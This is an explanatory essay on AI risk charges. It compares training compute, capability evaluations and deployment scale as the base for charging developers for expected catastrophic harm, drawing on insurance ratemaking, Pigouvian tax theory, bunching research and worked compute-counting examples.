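# Compute, capability or deployment scale as the base of an AI risk charge

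## What is an AI risk charge, and what is its base?

An AI risk charge is a payment that a government would require from an AI developer in advance. It is meant to reflect the expected catastrophic harm that the developer's activity imposes on other people, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. The idea borrows from pollution taxes and insurance, and it remains a proposal as of late 2026.

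The base of an AI risk charge is the measurable quantity officials use to work out the bill. The three main candidates are the computation a developer uses to train a model, the dangerous abilities the model shows in tests, and how much people use it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a concrete example of what "catastrophic" can mean. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model could do this by giving expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. These figures are minimums, and some people who propose risk charges also have human extinction in mind.

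### Why ask for the money in advance?

Courts usually make a firm pay damages after it hurts someone, and the prospect of paying gives the firm a reason to be careful. This stops working once the possible harm exceeds the firm's assets, because the firm would pay no more for a larger disaster than for one just large enough to bankrupt it. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, describes AI as an extreme case because many experts expect AI systems to pose risks that no insurer could cover, and the worst of these might leave nobody to sue.

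Some invented figures show the size of the gap. A developer worth $50 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. The owners can lose at most their $50 billion, so their own expected loss is $50 million a year, two hundred times smaller. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of disaster. It cuts the expected harm to the public by $5 billion a year, but the owners' expected loss by only $25 million. A firm that considers only its own finances won't buy it. The managers may have other reasons to care, including their own survival, but the threat of a lawsuit adds very little incentive.

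A charge in advance makes the developer pay for the risk while it is still solvent, whether or not the disaster happens. If the charge is $10 billion a year and falls to $5 billion once the safety measure is in place, the measure saves the developer $5 billion a year and becomes worth paying for. The developer might also abandon the project, which is the intended result if the project is worth less than the harm it risks. All of this assumes that the charge falls when the risk falls, which depends on the base.

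As Trout points out, no government can credibly promise to refuse relief to disaster victims or to let a critical industry collapse, so the public already insures AI developers without collecting a premium. (This insurance would fail in the case of extinction, since governments, like developers, would be unable to pay damages.) Trout's remedy is a mandatory indemnity fee on each training run.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed an alternative to charging developers in advance. Courts would award extra, punitive damages for smaller AI accidents that are correlated with the uninsurable kind, so that a developer that caused a smaller accident would also pay for the catastrophe it had risked. The government would then not have to choose a base. Trout objects that such damages would be legally unprecedented and perhaps unconstitutional, that the relevant smaller accidents may be hard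 to find, and that juries' estimates would vary so much that developers might benefit more from spending on good lawyers than on safety. The last objection seems the most serious, though a badly chosen base would also give developers poor incentives.

### The Pigouvian charge

The economic theory goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that markets go wrong when part of the cost of an activity falls on outsiders. Factory smoke was one of his examples. The neighbours bear the cost of the dirt, so the factory makes more smoke than it would if its owner bore that cost. Economists now call the neighbours' cost an externality. A Pigouvian charge equals the extra harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. If *H(q)* is the expected harm to others from a quantity *q* of the activity, the charge on each unit is *H′(q)*, the rate at which *H* rises with *q*.

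*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes three ways a firm can respond to a tax. It can do less of the taxed activity, switch to a less harmful substitute, or raise its prices, in which case its customers buy less. Any of these can reduce the harm, provided that the substitute is actually less harmful and not just untaxed. A firm can also pay the charge and continue as before, because the charge doesn't prohibit the activity.

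Faivre and Cen cite the standard warnings that corrective taxes work badly when officials cannot estimate the harm or cannot account for everything that affects it. Both problems apply to AI catastrophe. Faivre and Cen include it among the costs that developers do not bear, but they also call its probability and expected harm "inherently speculative". Because a government cannot measure that expected harm directly, it would have to base the charge on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm.

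One existing risk charge is the fee that US nuclear plant operators pay the government for indemnifying them against very large accidents. The government has set this fee by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. Maximum output is easy to verify and is presumably related to how bad an accident could be. But operators paid the same fee however well they trained their staff, so, as Trout observes, it cannot have encouraged care in anything except the choice of plant size at the design stage.

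### Base, rate and threshold

In the nuclear case, the base is power output and the fixed number is the rate, which is the price per unit of the base. The charge is the rate times the base. Many charges also have a threshold, a value of some measure above which the charge applies.

Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations a developer uses to train it. Large training runs take so many operations that lawmakers write the numbers as powers of ten. For example, 10^26 FLOP is a hundred trillion trillion operations.

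Suppose a government charges $2 million per 10^25 FLOP of training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 units of 10^25 FLOP. If the charge covers only the compute above the threshold, the developer owes for 40 units, or $80 million. If crossing the threshold makes the whole run chargeable, the developer owes $100 million. Under this second rule, a developer who increases a run from just under ten units to just over goes from owing nothing to owing about $20 million. Faivre and Cen warn that firms facing such a jump may restructure or stay just below the threshold.

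The government could raise the same $80 million by charging $1 per million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, if customers put 80 trillion tokens through the model in a year. The change of base would affect how the developer can lower its bill. It can lower a compute charge by training with less compute and a token charge by serving fewer tokens, but installing better safeguards lowers neither.

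### Revenue taxes and compute filters

Public debate about "taxing AI" is mostly about raising government revenue rather than charging for risk. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026), so if firms replace workers with AI, the government could lose revenue just as more people need help. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) work out which taxes could replace that revenue. In their model, the most that a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches one. They recommend a shift to taxes on consumption and then, if autonomous AI systems come to absorb much of the economy's resources, a tax on those systems' capital. In the simplest version, that tax's rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4 percent. In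 a footnote, they set aside taxes meant to make developers bear the cost of social harms or existential risk.

That footnote matters because Korinek and Lockwood's conclusions about particular bases don't apply to a risk charge. They give a compute tax only a secondary role for now because, as a tax on productive capital, it would discourage investment in AI infrastructure. If compute does track danger, discouraging some of that investment is the purpose of a risk charge. They favour token taxes on final consumers and would exempt business use. There would be no reason to exempt it from a risk charge, since a model that helps someone design a pathogen is just as dangerous on a corporate account. A finance ministry also wants a stable base for raising revenue, whereas shrinking the base is part of the aim of a corrective charge.

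The other source of confusion is the compute thresholds in existing AI regulation. These determine which models regulators examine, but developers don't pay a charge per FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, defends compute as an initial filter because it correlates with capability and risk, outsiders can verify it, and developers can report it early. The paper also calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and advises regulators to follow the filter with evaluations and risk assessments, rather than choose safety measures based on compute alone.

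A filter only sorts models into those that need evaluation and those that don't, and if it catches a harmless one, the developer faces some paperwork and a round of tests. A base has to be accurate along the whole scale because it determines how much each developer pays. If one model uses twice the threshold compute and another uses twenty times, the filter treats them the same and both are evaluated. Under a flat rate on every FLOP, the second developer pays ten times as much as the first, which makes sense only if the second model adds about ten times the expected harm. Evidence that compute works as a filter is therefore weak evidence that it would work as a base.

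### When each base can first be measured

Training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, is the only one of the three bases on which a government could charge a developer before the model exists. A developer first trains a large model in a long run to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of data, while software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. The developer then trains it further on chosen examples and on tasks with graded results. Every adjustment takes arithmetic. The developer can forecast the total before the run begins, since it has to reserve the chips and the time, and can count it when the run ends. The count may grow later, because the New York State Senate bill includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

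The next step is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do. The evaluations that matter here cover dangerous areas, testing whether a model can guide a novice towards a biological weapon, break into a computer network, or pursue a long task without supervision. Testers can start with partly trained versions that the developer saves during training, but they can't evaluate the finished model until training ends. By then, any dangerous ability already exists in a model on the developer's servers, though the public may not have used it.

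Deployment is the release of a model to users. Inference, which is running a trained model to produce outputs, starts before release, when testers and staff use the model. Deployment scale is how much a model is used, and it can be measured in users, tokens, inference compute or revenue. All of these are zero until somebody uses the model, and the year's total is known only at the end of the year. A charge on use would therefore come due gradually, as the risk arises. If the base were customers or revenue, a developer that kept its strongest model for its own research could owe nothing on it. New York's law also addresses internal use, requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risk from it, by default every three months.

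### Where the law stands in late 2026

Laws in both Europe and the United States use compute thresholds. The European Union uses them in classifying general-purpose models, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of such models up to 3 percent of their global annual turnover. These fines apply only when a provider breaks the rules, so a developer that complies pays nothing even if its model is very risky.

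New York comes closer to a levy on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring the act into line with California's frontier AI law. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must pay "pro rata shares" of the state's cost of administering the act, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without paying.

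Frontier AI companies are required to make this payment, and compute is part of the definition of who owes it, but it isn't a risk charge because the total depends on the state's administrative costs. If every developer's models became twice as dangerous, the total would stay the same unless the regulators needed more staff. The clause that creates the payment gives no formula for each developer's share. The payment may not last. DWT considers the New York and California laws prime targets for a federal challenge, since President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that they judge too burdensome.

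Most taxes on AI are still proposals, and data centers are a common target. Virginia's lawmakers, however, have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data-center electricity use. In Congress, Senator Ron Wyden has proposed an excise tax on data centers to help the communities and workers they affect, according to Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the biggest AI firms and put the shares in a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly wants to use tech profits to address job losses, as described in Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026).

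One federal proposal uses a measure of deployment scale as its base. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an excise tax on tokens, with the revenue going to housing construction, infrastructure, and child and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment. A token base would suit a risk charge on use, although the purpose of this tax is to pay for jobs.

Gordon and Patel complain that the debate turned to "which tax?" before lawmakers had settled what they wanted a tax to do, and the range of options supports their complaint. Ramzanali lists 34 possible AI taxes, including a robotaxi tax, a layoff tax and a water fee for data centers. Neither training compute nor the results of capability evaluations appears as a base in any of the 34 headings. Faivre and Cen do count catastrophe among the costs a tax might address, but even they suggest excess-profit or windfall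 taxes for the risks of large models, and they concede that these would not price any particular harm at the margin.

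## What makes a quantity a good base for a risk charge?

Insurers can't observe a customer's expected losses either, so they multiply a rate by something they can count, called the exposure base. Home insurers count house-years (one house covered for one year), and workplace-injury insurers count the employer's payroll. Insurers then adjust the price for other features of the customer.

### How insurers choose an exposure base

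Werner and Modlin, in a textbook for the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for people who price insurance, give three criteria for an exposure base. It should be directly proportional to expected loss. It should be practical, meaning objective and cheap to obtain and verify. The choice of base should also take account of any base the industry already uses.

A good base should be proportional to expected loss, which is a stricter requirement than correlation. A policy with two units of exposure should have twice the expected loss of an otherwise similar policy with one. Insuring a house for two years instead of one meets this test. Insuring a $200,000 house instead of a $100,000 house may not, because the expected loss is higher but not necessarily double. Werner and Modlin therefore prefer house-years as the base and use the amount of insurance to adjust the price afterwards.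 Training compute might be like house value, in that doubling it increases the danger but doesn't double it. An insurer would then still use compute to adjust the price but look for a different base.

Insurers can choose a less accurate base because it is more practical. Miles driven are an intuitive measure of a driver's exposure to accidents, but drivers can lie about their annual mileage, so car insurers typically count car-years. Devices that record mileage automatically may change this, and some long-haul trucking insurers already charge by the mile. For product liability, the best base in principle is the number of products in use, but manufacturers rarely know that number, so insurers use gross sales. Werner and Modlin point out that sales work better for a cup of coffee than for a lawnmower, which can hurt someone many years after its sale. An AI model with published parameters is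 more like the lawnmower, since anyone with a copy can keep running it.

Existing practice matters because changing a base sharply raises some customers' bills and leaves insurers with years of data in the wrong units. In the 1980s, there was pressure to replace payroll with hours worked for the medical part of workers' compensation, because payroll seemed unfair to unionized firms with higher wages. Insurers kept payroll, largely because they worried about the transition, and adjusted other parts of the formula. A government that starts with a poor base for a risk charge could have similar trouble replacing it.

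The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Ratemaking* (2001) adds that a base should respond to changes in exposure. Payroll is a better base than headcount for work-injury insurance because benefits depend on wages, so a general pay rise raises both the premium and the expected claims. An AI charge could have trouble meeting this test, because a measure that tracks danger well when lawmakers choose it may no longer do so a few years later.

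### A base the payer can reduce

An insurer can use a base that customers have little power to change, as long as the premiums cover the claims, but a corrective charge has to change what people do. Faivre and Cen therefore ask for a base that officials can verify from records, that is as close to the harm as measurement allows, and that the payer can still reduce. Car-years are easy to verify, but a driver can't reduce them by driving more carefully.

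Two bases aimed at the same problem can also produce different behaviour. Faivre and Cen give the example of data centers that strain the electricity grid. A tax on the electricity a center uses encourages it to use less, while a tax on the capacity it reserves encourages steadier demand. They suggest charging close to the customer when harm grows with use, and further upstream when the harm comes from production and is hard to reverse, as with the unrestricted availability of powerful models without safeguards. Catastrophic AI risk could arise at either point, so this advice doesn't settle where to charge.

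A base can pass an insurer's test of practicality and still give the payer almost no way to lower the charge by taking more care. The US nuclear indemnity fee, which is based on the heat output a reactor's license allows, is an example. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 140.7 Fees* sets a top rate of $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity. At that rate, the fee for a reactor licensed for three million kilowatts would be $90,000 a year. The rate falls in stages to $6 as the amount of government indemnity shrinks, and the minimum fee is $100 per reactor. An operator could reduce the fee by choosing a smaller plant, but would save nothing on it by spending a million dollars on better maintenance.

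The fee is now mainly a historical precedent. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the industry has so much coverage of its own that the federal indemnity obligations for large reactors have effectively disappeared. Under the current system, each plant site must buy $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident does more damage than that, every reactor of at least 100 megawatts pays an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The base for this second layer is the number of reactors, so a careful operator owes as much as the one that had the accident. Sharing the bill gives operators a financial reason to care about one another's safety, but they pay only after the damage is done.

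### How much a proxy loses

A bad base makes a government charge too much for some activities and too little for others. Suppose the right charge on an activity is $10 per unit and the government charges $12. People give up units that were worth between $10 and $12 to them after other costs, and society loses up to $2 on each, or $1 on average. If the government charges $14 instead, people give up twice as many units and the average loss per unit doubles, so the total loss is four times as large. The loss grows with the square of the error, and the same is true of undercharging.

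Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, use this fact to measure how good a base is with a common statistic, R². A linear regression draws the straight line through a set of points that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps. If the points show each product's harm against its value on the base, the line also gives the best available charge, a constant plus a rate times the base. R² is one minus the sum of the squared gaps around this line divided by the sum of the squared gaps around the average harm. It is 1 if the base predicts harm perfectly and 0 if it predicts nothing.

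Jacobsen and colleagues prove that the best charge on the base achieves a share of the attainable welfare gain equal to R². The attainable gain is the improvement from replacing a uniform charge, equal to the average harm across products, with an ideal Pigouvian charge, equal to each product's own harm.

They assume a competitive market in which harm to outsiders is the only market failure, there is no technological change, and no new products enter. Within that setting, the result needs these conditions:

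- Each product's harm per unit is fixed, whatever the charges are, and total harm is the sum over products of harm per unit times quantity.
- Quantities respond to charges at a constant rate over the range between the ideal charges and the actual ones.
- The error in a product's charge is uncorrelated with how strongly demand for that product responds to its own price.
- For pairs of products, multiplying the two errors gives a number that is uncorrelated with how readily buyers switch between the two.

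An invented example shows how the result works and how fragile it can be. There are four kinds of training run, A to D, with compute in units of 10^26 FLOP and expected harm in millions of dollars. Developers decide how many runs of each kind to do. A fifth kind, E, is developed later and is more efficient, using as little compute as A but being as dangerous as D.

| Run | Compute | Expected harm | Best charge with A–D only | Best charge with A–E |
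|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| D | 4 | 12 | 10.8 | 9.5 |
| E | 1 | 12 | – | 5.6 |

For the first four runs, the best-fitting line puts harm at 3.2 times compute minus 2. The squared gaps between actual harm and the average of 6 add up to 56, and those between actual harm and the line add up to 4.8, so R² is 1 − 4.8/56, or 0.91. Compute looks like an excellent base for these runs, but adding E cuts R² to 0.13. A and E have the same compute, so any charge based on compute must be the same for both, although E does six times the harm. Charges set by the new best-fitting line would be too high for A, B and C and too low for D and E.

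A compute charge with an R² of 0.13 can still remove most of the loss from having no charge. Suppose all five kinds respond equally to price and developers don't switch between them. A flat fee of $7.2 million per run, the average harm, would then remove 75 percent of that loss, and the best compute line would remove 79 percent. The R² is low because measuring compute adds little to the flat fee. If the law allowed only a rate times compute, with no fixed fee or exemption, the best rate would be about $2.8 million per unit and would remove 73 percent, slightly less than the flat fee.

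Real policies also vary widely in how closely their base tracks harm. For years, US fuel-economy rules relied on a 1978 laboratory test that overstated how far cars could travel on a gallon. When Jacobsen and colleagues compared the old ratings with newer, more accurate ones, they found an R² above 0.97, so the old test's random errors would do little harm if the regulator corrected for the average overstatement. But when they compared fuel-economy ratings with the carbon dioxide each car model emits over its lifetime, the R² was only 0.29, because some models last for many more miles than others and the ratings don't account for this. Leaving out how far cars are driven lowered the R² far more than measuring fuel economy imprecisely, which is a reason to worry about a compute charge that doesn't account for how much people use a model.

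When the condition about switching fails, R² can overstate or understate what the charge achieves. It overstates the effect if buyers switch mainly between products with similar values on the base, because they can change products without changing the bill much. This could easily happen with AI if models with similar training compute compete for the same customers. R² understates what the charge achieves if buyers switch mainly between products with similar errors in their charges.

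### Payers respond to the measure

The R² result assumes that products stay fixed, but real firms redesign them. Some redesigns reduce the measured quantity or the charge owed without reducing the harm.

Japan's fuel-economy rules, for example, set easier targets for heavier cars. The targets drop in steps, so a car that gains just enough weight to cross a step gets an easier one. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) compares the clusters of cars at those weights with the smooth spread that would otherwise be expected. It estimates that manufacturers made about 10 percent of Japanese vehicles heavier in response to the rules, by 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which works against the policy's purpose, and they are more dangerous to people outside them. The paper roughly estimates the resulting loss at $1 billion a year.

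Economists call this clustering bunching, and a step in an AI risk charge would encourage it. Take the earlier example of a $2 million charge per 10^25 FLOP, in the version that applies to the whole run once it crosses 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and each 10^25 FLOP beyond the threshold is worth $10 million to it. The full run would incur $24 million in charges. Stopping just below the threshold would avoid the charge and lose $20 million in value, so the developer stops there. It would do the same with any planned run between 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. Runs would therefore cluster just below the threshold, with a gap above it, even though a model just below the line is hardly any safer than one just above.

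If the government charged only for compute above the threshold, the developer would owe $4 million on the planned run and would go ahead with it. Faivre and Cen give the problem with thresholds as one reason to consider excess-profit taxes instead.

Firms respond to cutoffs even when no tax depends on them. US fuel-economy labels round to whole numbers, and R&D World reports research by Joel Slemrod and James Sallee showing that carmakers adjusted their vehicles to land just past the point where the label rounds up. If AI models had a published danger rating, developers might similarly adjust their models to land just inside a better rating, whether or not the government based a charge on it.

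A smooth schedule removes the bunching but not the incentive to game the measure. The US fuel-economy standards that Ito and Sallee describe use a sloping line instead of steps, so making any car's footprint (the rectangle between its wheels) slightly larger earns it a slightly easier target. In Ito and Sallee's model, the damage is greater when firms can change the measured attribute more easily. Officials designing a risk charge would therefore want to know how easily a developer could lower the base without reducing the danger.

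That test shouldn't be decisive, because a base that firms partly game can still be worth using if the alternatives are worse. Ito and Sallee also simulated a single fuel-economy target for all Japanese cars. If manufacturers couldn't trade credits with one another, the weight-based rule did better overall, despite the weight it added to cars, because it spread the cost of compliance more evenly. A single target with trading did better still.

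### Where catastrophic risk strains the theory

Researchers calculate R² for carbon dioxide from records of how far cars travel and how much fuel they burn. No records show the expected harm from each AI model, so researchers would have to estimate that harm to calculate R² for AI catastrophe.

Estimates of harm can be good enough if their errors are random. Jacobsen and colleagues show that when the errors average zero and are unrelated to the true harm and to the base, the fitted line is still right on average, and R² is too low by a known proportion. If half the variation in the estimates is noise, a measured R² of 0.4 implies a true value of 0.8. But experts who judge a model's danger probably consider how much compute went into it. If they overrate the importance of compute, their errors will rise with it, and the regression will make compute look like a better base than it is. Trout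 proposes regular surveys that ask experts, for example, how likely a given disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of compute. The answers could help set a rate on compute, but they couldn't independently show that compute was the right base, because the experts would have been asked to judge risk from compute.

Catastrophic harm is also extremely uneven. If run D's expected harm in the example of runs A to D rises from $12 million to $1,200 million, the best-fitting line has a fairly high R² of 0.60, but the charges are far from the expected harm. Run C pays $483 million for $6 million of expected harm, run A's developer receives a $236 million subsidy, and run D pays $842 million, well short of the harm it risks. The line fits badly because one run accounts for almost all the harm. Developers are also unlikely to respond at a constant rate across such a wide range of charges,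 since some would cancel their projects long before the top of that range.

Another problem is that the risks from different models can't always be added together. Tons of carbon dioxide from different cars can be, at least for the purposes of a car tax, but extinction risks can't, because humanity can go extinct only once. Two independent projects that each carry a 10 percent chance of extinction carry a 19 percent chance together, not 20. The difference is small in that case, but it can be much larger when models substitute for each other. Suppose two developers release equally capable models, and either one would give a terrorist all the help needed to build a biological weapon. Withdrawing only one model would leave the danger unchanged, so neither adds any harm while the other is available. If the charge equaled that added harm, both developers would owe nothing, even though withdrawing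 both models would remove the danger. Any base that scores each model separately has this problem, because a model's contribution to the risk depends partly on what other models can already do.

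## How would training compute be counted and charged?

Trout's indemnity fee on each training run is the fullest proposal for charging by compute. Every developer that trains above a threshold of effective compute would pay it. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by an efficiency factor, which a government agency would estimate. The fee would rise with effective compute, but lawmakers wouldn't choose the rate.

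### Pricing the fee by survey

Under Trout's scheme, a government agency would estimate the damage from each of several possible disasters, and a survey of experts would supply the probabilities. Trout describes the fee in words, but it is easy to write as an expected loss:

*F(x) = p₁(x)L₁ + p₂(x)L₂ + …*

*p₁(x)* is the experts' estimate of the chance that a model trained with effective compute *x* causes disaster 1 within a set period. *L₁* is the agency's estimate of the damage from that disaster. Each further disaster adds a term of the same kind.

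Suppose the agency asks experts about two disasters, a pandemic costing $5 trillion and a cyberattack costing $200 billion. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, they put the chances at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, so the fee is $50 million plus $20 million, or $70 million. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, they put the chances at 1 in 20,000 and 3 in 10,000, so the fee is $310 million. The fee rises about 4.4 times for ten times the compute, but that ratio depends on the experts' estimates, which are invented here. The fee doesn't cover any disaster the agency forgets to ask about.

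Nobody can check the experts' answers against outcomes, since most of these disasters will never occur and some would leave no survivors. Trout therefore relies on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the other experts will answer. An answer earns money if it is more common than the experts predicted. If 30 percent of experts choose a particular probability range and the average prediction was 20 percent, that answer scores the natural logarithm of 30/20, or about 0.4. An answer that 20 percent choose when the average prediction was 40 percent scores about −0.7. The method works because people who sincerely hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people do. Each expert should therefore expect the others to underestimate how common the expert's own honest answer is.

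This can make experts answer honestly, but it can't correct a mistaken belief about compute that they all share. Honesty is also the best strategy only for someone who expects most of the others to be honest. Trout would therefore have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, fine anyone who colludes, and forbid participants from polling experts privately just before the official survey.

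Developers would take part in the survey because they know things that outsiders don't, and they can give a probability that reflects this information without revealing it. But they also pay the fee, so they have a reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests either making the survey payments large enough to outweigh this incentive or ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. The second option would still let a developer raise its competitors' fees by overstating the risk.

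The survey would take place about once a year, and the fee scale would stay fixed in between. A developer that had skipped the latest survey couldn't train a new frontier model. Trout argues that developers would learn from the questions which risks to reduce if they want lower fees. But this incentive is weak when compute is the base. A developer's safety work lowers its fee only if it persuades the experts that models of that size have become safer in general, and then competitors' fees fall too (unless the survey also covers individual developers).

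### Multiplying parameters by data

Sammet and Wale wrote a more mechanical proposal for a hackathon on AI governance, with the stated aim of slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence. They considered a flat fee per byte of training data and rejected it, because it would fall heavily on harmless projects with large datasets, such as medical imaging. Their fee multiplies the data by the size of the model:

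*fee = parameters × bytes of data × price − exemption*

If the result is negative, the fee is zero. The price depends on the type of data. Sammet and Wale set it so that the fee for a language model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text would be $1 billion. With no exemption, the fee for a skin-cancer detector with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images would then be 73 cents.

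Anyone who trains an existing model further pays the fee for the final model minus the fee for the model they started with. A company that trains somebody else's model on a little more data therefore pays only for the additional training.

The arithmetic in a training run is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by the data processed, so a charge on parameters multiplied by dataset size is nearly a charge on compute. The two differ when a developer trains on the same data repeatedly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a language model that went through a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times. A compute charge would cover all ten trillion tokens of training, while a charge based on dataset size would cover only 61 billion. Counting operations directly avoids this undercount.

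### Linear and convex schedules

Sammet and Wale chose a linear schedule, in which doubling the compute doubles the charge. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposes a convex schedule, in which the tax on a training run rises more than proportionally with model size, compute and data. Mowshowitz argues that the biggest runs carry the most danger and that smaller models can do much of the useful work. The post gives no formula, so the table uses a charge proportional to the square of compute as an example. Both schedules charge $1 billion for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

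| Training run | Linear charge | Convex charge |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $10 million | $0.1 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $100 million | $10 million |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | $500 million | $250 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 × 10^27 FLOP | $2 billion | $4 billion |

The convex schedule nearly exempts small models, which Sammet and Wale also see as its attraction. But developers can lower the bill by splitting training into stages. If a developer trains a model in ten stages of 10^26 FLOP each and the government bills each stage separately, the developer owes $100 million instead of $1 billion. On the linear schedule, the developer owes $1 billion either way.

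The government can close this gap by billing each stage for the increase in the model's cumulative total, as in Sammet and Wale's subtraction. But officials then need a reliable record of all the earlier training, which they may not have if a different company did it. With a purely linear charge, they need to know only how much training is new. Adding a threshold makes cumulative records necessary again, because if the first 10^26 FLOP of every stage were exempt, a developer could train a model of any size in exempt stages.

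A convex schedule also depends heavily on the government knowing what size of model is dangerous. Sammet and Wale imagine a government that sets a prohibitive fee of $1 trillion at the size it expects to be dangerous, and then someone builds an equally dangerous model half as big. A linear fee on that model would be $500 billion, which is still prohibitive, but a steeply convex one might be only $1 million. In the table, if models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^27, the linear charge is a tenth of what the government intended and the convex charge is a hundredth.

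Uncertainty about how much compute makes a model dangerous may justify a charge that rises more slowly than compute. Suppose experts agree that models become dangerous suddenly at some level of compute, and see a 10 percent chance that this happens by 10^26 FLOP, a 50 percent chance by 10^27 and a 90 percent chance by 10^28. If every dangerous model does the same expected harm, the expected harm to charge for rises only ninefold while compute rises a hundredfold. Mowshowitz's convex schedule would be right if danger grew at an accelerating rate as models got larger. An advantage of Trout's survey is that it doesn't require assuming either shape.

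All these schedules base the charge on a model's absolute size. A commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal thought that the first company to reach a new size adds far more risk than those that follow, and suggested charging developers only for models close in size to the largest in existence. This would take account of what other models can already do. But a developer's bill could then fall because a competitor had trained a larger model, which would be awkward to explain to the public.

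### Chips owned and compute used

A government could avoid counting operations by taxing the chips themselves. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht (2026) distinguishes taxes on the stock of computing equipment, such as chips and data centers, from taxes on the flow of its output, such as tokens and AI services, and credits the distinction to Korinek and Lockwood. A charge on training compute also taxes a flow, but it covers the operations used to make a model rather than what the model later produces.

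Chips are easier to count than operations, and Mowshowitz points out that taxing them would also create a record of where they are. But a chip tax is a crude way to charge for risk, because the owner pays the same amount whether the chips train a frontier model, forecast the weather or sit idle. A charge on training compute at least distinguishes one enormous run from a thousand small ones on the same equipment.

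Albrecht doubts that a legislature could define taxable compute. A narrow definition would let firms relabel their work, and a broad one would tax video games and autocorrect. A high threshold for each model would exempt those uses. A leading AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might achieve 40 percent of that in training, so a single chip would need almost 8,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Relabeling is a more serious problem, because someone has to decide which operations count toward a model's total.

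### Two ways to count the operations

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Take 25,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 percent utilization:

*25,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP*

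The parameter method ignores the chips and works from the design of the model. To predict the next token, the computer performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, so each token of training needs about six operations per parameter. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens:

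*6 × 4 × 10^11 × 3.6 × 10^13 ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP*

Some models use only part of their network for each token, in which case only the active parameters count.

In practice, the two methods' estimates differ more than this. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the methods in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that shares its main title with the paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 23 comparisons, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier work found differences of up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use an average. (The main text recommends the geometric mean and the annex the harmonic mean, but the two differ by only about 1 percent when the estimates are a factor of 1.4 apart.) If regulators had to choose one method, Erben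 and colleagues would mostly favor hardware, because it is simple and doesn't require developers to reveal a model's design.

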